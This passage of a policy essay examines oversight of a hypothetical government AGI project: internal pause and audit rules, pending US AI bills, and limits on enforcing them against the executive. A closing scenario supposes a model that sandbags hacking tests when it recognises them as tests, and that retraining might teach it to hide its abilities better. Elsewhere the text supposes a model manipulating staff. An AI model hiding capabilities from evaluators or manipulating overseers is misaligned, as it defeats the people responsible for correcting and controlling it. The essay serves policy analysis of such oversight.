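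Even without exemptions, a 25-year limit on secrecy would have led to earlier exposure in only two of the eight American cases, SHAMROCK and the plutonium injections. A five-year limit would have done so in four. Records of safety tests could probably come out sooner than the models themselves, because a five-year-old model is likely to be obsolete.

### The seven safety features

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* gives the fullest design for checks inside a government-run AGI project. It sets out three priorities, though its abstract mentions four. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to control AI more capable than people, stay free to abandon the race if the evidence is bad, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI.

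Seven safety features would put this into practice. One is a system of reports and dissent channels to carry bad news upward. Hastings-Woodhouse models its emergency messages on CRITIC, a network that in its first year cut the time for urgent intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

Rules for pausing would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The halt would be short unless more senior people extended it. Staff would have to give the auditors and risk monitors a written justification within about an hour, and credible cases would reach the board and a senior executive official within several more hours. The president could also order a halt.

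A large majority of the board would have to approve each major stage, including the start of training and the model's first use inside the project. The technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. American nuclear regulators, for example, require designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for a very capable AI model.

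A separate audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would look for holes in the safety work, and risk monitors would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. An office separate from the developers would track China's progress, because the developers would have a reason to exaggerate it. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. Another team, probably in an Energy Department laboratory, would develop ways to verify a treaty limiting AI. Finally, the project would have a plan for AI that does research, with a hard limit on how much it may speed up the work. If research went 30 times faster, human reviewers might need 30 times as many hours to keep up.

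Hastings-Woodhouse expects these rules to delay AGI, because researchers cannot yet produce convincing safety cases for models much more capable than today's. She thinks the project should accept the delay. Leaders who created the project to win a race might drop the rules to avoid the delay, so the board's legal authority matters more than the internal procedures.

### What Congress is considering

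Democratic leaders have not decided whether to create a special committee on AI. Representative Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee, a temporary panel for one subject. Lau and colleagues report that Senator Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee of both chambers, lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and that Schumer has not said where he stands.

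House members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which is meant to use its members' contacts to find out quickly what happened in an AI incident. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas or withhold funding. Contacts worked well enough when companies could talk to legislators, but staff on a classified project would need permission to do so.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would regulate the most advanced AI. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

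| Bill | Who examines the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the licence that a model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

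The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release. Its rules on human oversight could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, describes its emergency power as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs). That power would apply almost at once, but most other measures would not apply for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest problem.

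Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. His bill would give a legal basis to something close to what the Trump administration already does without one. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says this practice became formal in July, when the government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. A licence would at least produce a decision that a company could challenge in court.

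The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for stopping a model. An outside verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. According to the July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one, and could renew the 90-day suspension only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and appeal to a federal court, and Congress would receive every order. Trahan's revised version would add audits of AI that helps build its successors.

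The House is also considering a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it.

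### If the developer were the government

These bills are mostly about companies. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a developer as an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue over three years, and outside verification only to those with more than $5 billion. A secret government laboratory might have no revenue. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful federal activity. The kill switch bill would not cover such a laboratory either, because it applies only when a system offered to others brings in at least $500 million in revenue.

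A consortium could still fall under these bills, since its member companies would have revenue, but the companies' lawyers might argue that work on a government contract is lawful federal activity. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors could close this gap by naming federal projects in the final text.

Even if Congress extended all three bills to the government, they would be hard to enforce. The commerce secretary, whom the president can fire, would have to stop a project the president had approved. SAFE's evaluators would be federal employees, working for the same president as the people they were evaluating. Fines would achieve little, because a department would be paying the Treasury with money from the Treasury. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others, but people can sue the federal government only where Congress has consented, and that consent excludes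 many policy decisions.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a licence to a private power station, but Congress left most of the government's own weapons plants outside its authority. More than 40 years after the first of those plants opened, Congress gave them a separate safety board, which can only make recommendations. AI law could develop in the same way, with binding rules for companies but only advice for the government, unless legislators deliberately prevent it.

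Oversight is most likely to bind a government project when the executive is not responsible for enforcing it. A joint congressional committee could refuse to authorise the next year's funding. A court whose lawyers have security clearances could forbid a training run if Congress had required the court's approval in advance. Inspectors general and expert boards would be useful for finding problems, but they would need a committee or court to act on what they found.

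### Leaks, delay and capture

Officials will object that more overseers mean more leaks. In November 1949, while Truman was still deciding about the hydrogen bomb, Senator Edwin Johnson of the joint committee said on television that scientists wanted a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret paper about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train. It was an extract from a history that the committee's staff had compiled, and nobody found it. These were real losses, though Klaus Fuchs and the other spies inside the Manhattan Project did far more damage.

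Grimes's formula gives a rough estimate of the added risk. If 60 cleared overseers join a project with 5,000 insiders and are as likely as anyone else to expose it, the yearly chance of exposure rises by about 1 percent of its previous value. If automation has cut the insiders to 156, it rises by nearly 40 percent, though only from 3.8 to 5.2 percent a year even at the high FBI rate. The objection is therefore stronger for a small, automated project, which also has the fewest people to notice misconduct.

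Overseers don't need to see everything. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a proposal for auditors to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the computation itself. A joint committee could use a similar method to confirm that a project had stopped, without learning how its models worked.

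The objection that oversight causes delay is harder to answer. If the length of task that AI models can handle doubles every four months, a two-week halt would leave the project's models handling tasks about 8 percent shorter than they otherwise could have by then. A project might absorb several such halts. A long pause while scientists worked out how to make a safety case could use up a lead of a few months, and the rival might not stop. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that in this case the United States should tell China it has paused, show it evidence of the danger if possible and seek a treaty. China would have a reason to listen if its own models were likely to develop the same fault, but it might suspect a trick. Overseers can at least check that the project really is in a race before it takes risks to win.

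Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the main evidence that a project can capture its overseers. Some members served for decades, which gave them expertise but also a stake in the program's success. Fixed terms on the committee and separate bodies for promoting and restraining the project would reduce this risk. But if oversight is split among too many bodies, a secret program could exploit the division by telling each of them a little. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that the Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees.

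Because the project might employ most of the leading researchers, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting overseers from outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research. Hastings-Woodhouse also cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Allied governments could also supply overseers. Belfield thinks a project run by the United States with its allies would be more legitimate and harder to misuse than a purely national one, though allies who had invested in its success could lose their independence too.

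### One test result in two projects

Suppose an engineer on a classified Defense Department project tests a model halfway through its training. It does badly on hacking tests when it seems to recognise them as tests and very well when it does not, so it may be hiding what it can do. The table shows what would happen to her result in a project with only today's general checks and in one with the stronger devices.

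| Time | Today's checks | With the stronger devices |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | She tells her manager, who orders another test while training continues | She asks the designated colleague to halt the run, and the auditors receive her reasons |
| First day | Nobody outside the team knows | The board and a senior official have her report |
| First week | The team retrains the model until the odd results disappear | The joint committee's cleared staff read the same report |
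| First month | The director tells the White House that the team has fixed a fault | Outside evaluators repeat the tests, and a cleared lawyer argues against resuming |
| Second month | The model starts writing code for its successor | The board votes on whether training may resume |
| Later | A few senior legislators hear that testing is on schedule, and the public may learn years afterwards | The test records become public after five years |

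Overseers can be misinformed even if nobody lies to them. A manager may believe that a second round of training stopped a model from hiding its abilities, when it might have taught the model to hide them better. An engineer could complain to the inspector general, but the secretary of defense could block the inquiry. Congress would learn that the secretary had blocked it, and a good committee might then ask questions.

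Following the right-hand column after a false alarm would lose about two months of training. If the model's time horizon doubles every four months, it would be about 30 percent shorter than without the delay. A saboteur could deliberately cause a shorter delay, but the need for senior approval would limit the halt to about an hour unless others found the saboteur's claim credible.

If the danger is real and the president wants to continue, he could dismiss enough board members to leave the board without a quorum. The lawsuits over the 2025 dismissals suggest that the members would not get their jobs back quickly. The inspectors general waited eight months for a ruling, which did not reinstate them. The outcome would then depend on whether the law allowed training to continue without a quorum. Government surveillance continued after the privacy board lost its quorum. If the law forbade training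 without the board's approval, the run could not lawfully resume until the Senate confirmed replacements.

The president might order the staff to restart it anyway. The designated colleague could refuse, and the joint committee could cut off the next year's money. A court could intervene sooner, and under Justice Jackson's reasoning in the steel case the president's power would be at its weakest, because Congress had expressly forbidden the restart. But courts have been reluctant to let individual legislators sue over the executive's conduct. Congress would need to give the board's members, including those he had dismissed, the right to sue and to use the classified evidence.

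None of this would help if the model had hidden its abilities so well that the engineer noticed nothing, because every later step depends on her report.
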